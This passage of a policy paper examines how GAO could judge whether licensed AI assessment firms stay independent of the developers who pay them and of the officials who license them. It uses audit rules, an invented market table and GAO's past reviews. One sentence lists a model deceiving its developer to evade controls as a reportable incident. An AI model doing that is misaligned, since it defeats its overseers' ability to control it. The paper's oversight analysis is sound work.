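A firm that goes over 15% two years in a row must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before the firm gives its opinion. After five years in a row, it must give up the client, unless a regulator or professional body agrees that staying is in the public interest, for example because no other firm could do the work. For other clients, the threshold is 30%, and the firm must consider an outside review after five years.

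An IVO with *n* equal clients gets 1/*n* of its fees from each. It would need at least seven clients to stay within the 15% threshold, which is more than the whole market is likely to have, and at least four to stay within the 30% threshold. An IVO that charged $10 million for an assessment could also stay within 15% by earning other fees, but its fees would have to total about $67 million.

This rule strongly favours big accounting firms, which may not be the best testers. It can also make them look more independent than they are, since a partner whose only client is OpenAI depends on OpenAI even if the firm doesn't. IFAC therefore also treats a partner's or an office's dependence on one client as a threat to independence.

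GAO would do better to use 15% as a trigger for a second team's review than as a pass mark. It should count all of an IVO's income, including any donations as well as fees, and add the value of free computing. If nearly every specialist IVO exceeded the threshold, GAO could reasonably conclude that the payment system needed to change.

### Independence from the government that grants licences

An Under Secretary who wanted the military to use a model might pressure an IVO to assess it favourably, while another might want a harsh assessment for a company that had criticised the President. The IVO would know that the Under Secretary could declare its methods obsolete and revoke its licence, and it would also want to keep the legal defence that comes with following official guidance.

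The Yellow Book covers only part of this. It requires auditors to be independent of whoever is responsible for the subject of the audit, here the developer, but not of whoever ordered the audit. However, its definition of undue influence includes pressure from any outside source, so it would cover an official who pressed an IVO to change a finding.

GAO is well placed to look for this kind of pressure, because most of the evidence would be in Commerce's own files. It could check:

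- whether officials contacted an IVO about a report before the IVO finished it;
- whether the Under Secretary ordered extra assessments mostly for companies that the administration disliked;
- whether revocations tended to follow findings that embarrassed the government;
- how much each IVO earned from federal contracts.

GAO could do this under its general power to evaluate government programmes, even though section 7 doesn't require it. Congress should still add the requirement to section 7, because an annual duty is harder to drop when the subject becomes politically awkward.

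The Yellow Book also lists, among its protections for government auditors, a rule that the legislature must hear the reasons if the head of an audit organisation is removed. Congress could similarly require the Under Secretary to send it written reasons for every revoked licence.

### Testing the results

All these indicators measure temptation or pressure. To find out whether an IVO's judgement actually bent, GAO would have to look at its findings.

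The most direct test is to have a second IVO repeat the assessment without knowing what the first one found. The Under Secretary can order this but GAO can't, so GAO would depend on the official whose licensing it was reviewing. Even then, two IVOs that both hoped for work from the same five developers might be lenient in the same way, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence of independence than it seemed.

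GAO could also compare favourable reports with later incidents. Catastrophes should be too rare for this, but developers must also report lesser events, such as the theft of model weights or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls. If an IVO had praised a developer's security two months before a theft, GAO could check whether the IVO had examined the weakness the thieves used. Counting incidents alone would be misleading, because a developer with good monitoring will notice and report more of them.

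An audit body can also test independence by looking at developers that switch IVOs. A developer might leave one IVO after a harsh report and hire another that promptly passes it. GAO tried something related in 2003, when it identified companies that had corrected their published accounts and checked whether they had recently changed auditors, to learn how much a new auditor's "fresh look" was worth. A pass after a switch is hard to interpret, because the developer may have fixed its problems before the second assessment.

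### An invented market of four IVOs and five clients

The figures in this example are invented. Five developers each pay $10 million a year for assessments. IVO A has two of them as clients, and B, C and D have one each. B is a large accounting firm, C is a nonprofit with donors, and D is a start-up with no other income.

| IVO | Total income | Largest client's share | Draft findings softened | Staff who joined a client |
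|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $25 million | 40% | 3 of 20 | 1 of 40 |
| B | $2 billion | 0.5% | 1 of 25 | 0 of 30 |
| C | $20 million | 50% | 2 of 18 | 3 of 25 |
| D | $10 million | 100% | 9 of 15 | 1 of 20 |

This table covers the whole market, so GAO can learn from it without statistical tests. Every IVO except B is far above 15%. D softened 60% of its findings, while the other three together softened about 10%. GAO could read D's nine changes one by one. If no new evidence supported seven of them, GAO would have a strong case that the client was influencing the reports.

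C's staff moves are more ambiguous. Three departures out of 25 people is the highest rate in the table, but with one fewer, the rate would be fairly ordinary. B gets a tiny share of its income from its client, but that is reassuring only if the firm doesn't also want to sell consulting services to AI companies, which GAO would need to ask about.

The IVOs' verdicts would reveal much less. Suppose D has passed its client five years running. If a fair assessor had a 50% chance of passing any developer in any year, five passes in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. But there are three IVOs with a single client, and the chance that at least one of them would have such a run is about 9%. A developer's results are also correlated from year to year, because one with good safeguards this year will probably have them next year. D's run of passes might therefore mean that it is lenient, or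 just that it has the safest client.

A repeat assessment helps, though slowly. Say GAO starts with a 20% suspicion that D is lenient. A second team would overturn 40% of a lenient IVO's favourable findings, and 10% of a fair one's because good assessors sometimes disagree. If the second team overturns one of D's findings, the two explanations become equally likely:

- lenient and overturned: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08
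- fair and overturned: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

If the second team overturns the finding, the suspicion rises to 50%, and a second overturned finding would raise it to 80%. If the team confirms the finding, the suspicion falls only to 14%. With one repeat a year, GAO would need years to clear D or to build a good case against it.

The audit body could learn faster from individual tests. Suppose D reported that the model refused 38 of 40 dangerous requests, and the second team found that it refused only 25 of the same 40. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 tries. The audit body still wouldn't know whether D was biased or just worse at getting round a model's safeguards, but either would be a reason to doubt D's reports.

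Suppose one of A's clients leaves after two harsh reports and hires D, which passes its model. GAO could ask the Under Secretary to have D test a stored copy of the model that A had criticised. If D passed the old model too, the developer's improvements couldn't explain why A and D reached different results. Either D was more lenient than A or they had used different methods, and GAO could compare the methods.

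A small market also makes it hard to publish the results. GAO must keep agency records as confidential as the agency is required to. If it published only an average, readers would see that IVOs softened 19% of their findings, but not that one IVO did most of the softening. Publishing a table without names wouldn't protect confidentiality much, because anyone in the industry could recognise the start-up with one client. GAO's confidentiality rule doesn't allow it to withhold information from Congress, so the committees could get the details, but hospitals, insurers and other users of the reports might not.

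### What happened after GAO's earlier reviews

GAO has reviewed private checkers several times, with mixed results.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required GAO to study whether companies should have to change audit firms after a set number of years. GAO surveyed audit firms and 330 Fortune 1000 companies, and received replies from 201 chief financial officers and 191 audit committee chairs. Nearly all the large audit firms and companies said the costs of requiring these changes would probably exceed the benefits. GAO estimated from their answers that changing auditors could add costs equal to 43% to 128% of a normal year's audit fee. About 59% of the large audit firms said they would probably move their best staff to other clients as a contract neared its end.

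Self-interest can't fully explain these answers. They came from the people rotation would have inconvenienced, but the investors, regulators and consumer groups GAO also interviewed mostly agreed with them. GAO concluded that rotation might not be the most efficient remedy, and advised regulators to monitor the new law's other reforms first. Eight years later, the American audit regulator was still preparing to study term limits for audit firms, according to a newspaper headline cited by the campaign group Better Markets. Companies can still keep the same audit firm indefinitely.

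The same law ordered a study of concentration in the audit market. In 2003 GAO found that only a few firms could audit large public companies. The four biggest audited 78% of public companies, or 99% measured by sales. Accounting Today's *An Uncertain, and Scary Future* adds that 88% of the companies GAO surveyed wouldn't consider a firm outside those four.

GAO returned to the subject five years later in *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), for which it interviewed the four firms, surveyed their smaller rivals and almost 600 companies, and built a statistical model of audit fees. Hickman, writing for a trade magazine, reports that GAO found no harmful effect of concentration on fees. According to PLANSPONSOR's *No Action Needed for Public Co. Audit Market Dominance*, GAO also considered proposals from others for reducing concentration, including a cap on auditors' liability, but none had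 wide support. The report made no recommendations, and the same four firms still dominate the market.

In 2012, GAO reviewed how credit rating agencies get paid. It described several alternatives to payment by the companies that issue the bonds and offered criteria for comparing them, but those companies still pay for the ratings.

GAO's work on hospitals had more effect. American hospitals could qualify for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, by passing an inspection by a private accreditor, the Joint Commission. State inspectors then re-inspected a sample of those hospitals. In 2004 GAO reported that the Joint Commission had failed to identify most of the hospitals where state inspectors found serious deficiencies. In 2008 Congress ended the special legal status that had limited Medicare officials' power over the Joint Commission.

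The difference may be partly luck, but in the hospital review GAO could compare the private checker's findings with those of a second team that had inspected the same hospitals. The other reviews mostly lacked such a comparison, and Congress could much more easily disregard opinions about whether auditors were independent enough.

### Whether an annual report would discipline the market

Supporters of section 7 can argue that a yearly review would change behaviour even though GAO can't punish anyone. An IVO that expected GAO to read its drafts might be more reluctant to soften a finding. The reviews of audit firms were years apart, whereas an annual report could show whether the previous year's problems were getting worse.

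If GAO documented an IVO's loss of independence, which is a ground for revoking its licence under the bill, the Under Secretary would find it hard to claim ignorance. Developers might also avoid an IVO that GAO had criticised, since its favourable reports would no longer impress insurers or customers.

The argument against GAO review is that it would mostly describe the market. GAO can't fine an IVO, revoke a licence or order a repeat assessment. It has no right to the records that would best show whether a client had influenced a report, and confidentiality could keep its strongest criticisms from the public. If only three IVOs were licensed, the Under Secretary might agree with a critical report and still not act on it.

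As the bill stands, the sceptics are probably right. GAO could reliably report who pays IVOs, how many there are and whether the Under Secretary enforces the conflict rules, but it could rarely show that an IVO had become lenient. The hospital case suggests that GAO could do so more often if it had results from a second team. Having a second team repeat a random 20% of the tests in every assessment would supply those results each year, and a right to see IVOs' drafts would help GAO find out why the two teams disagreed.
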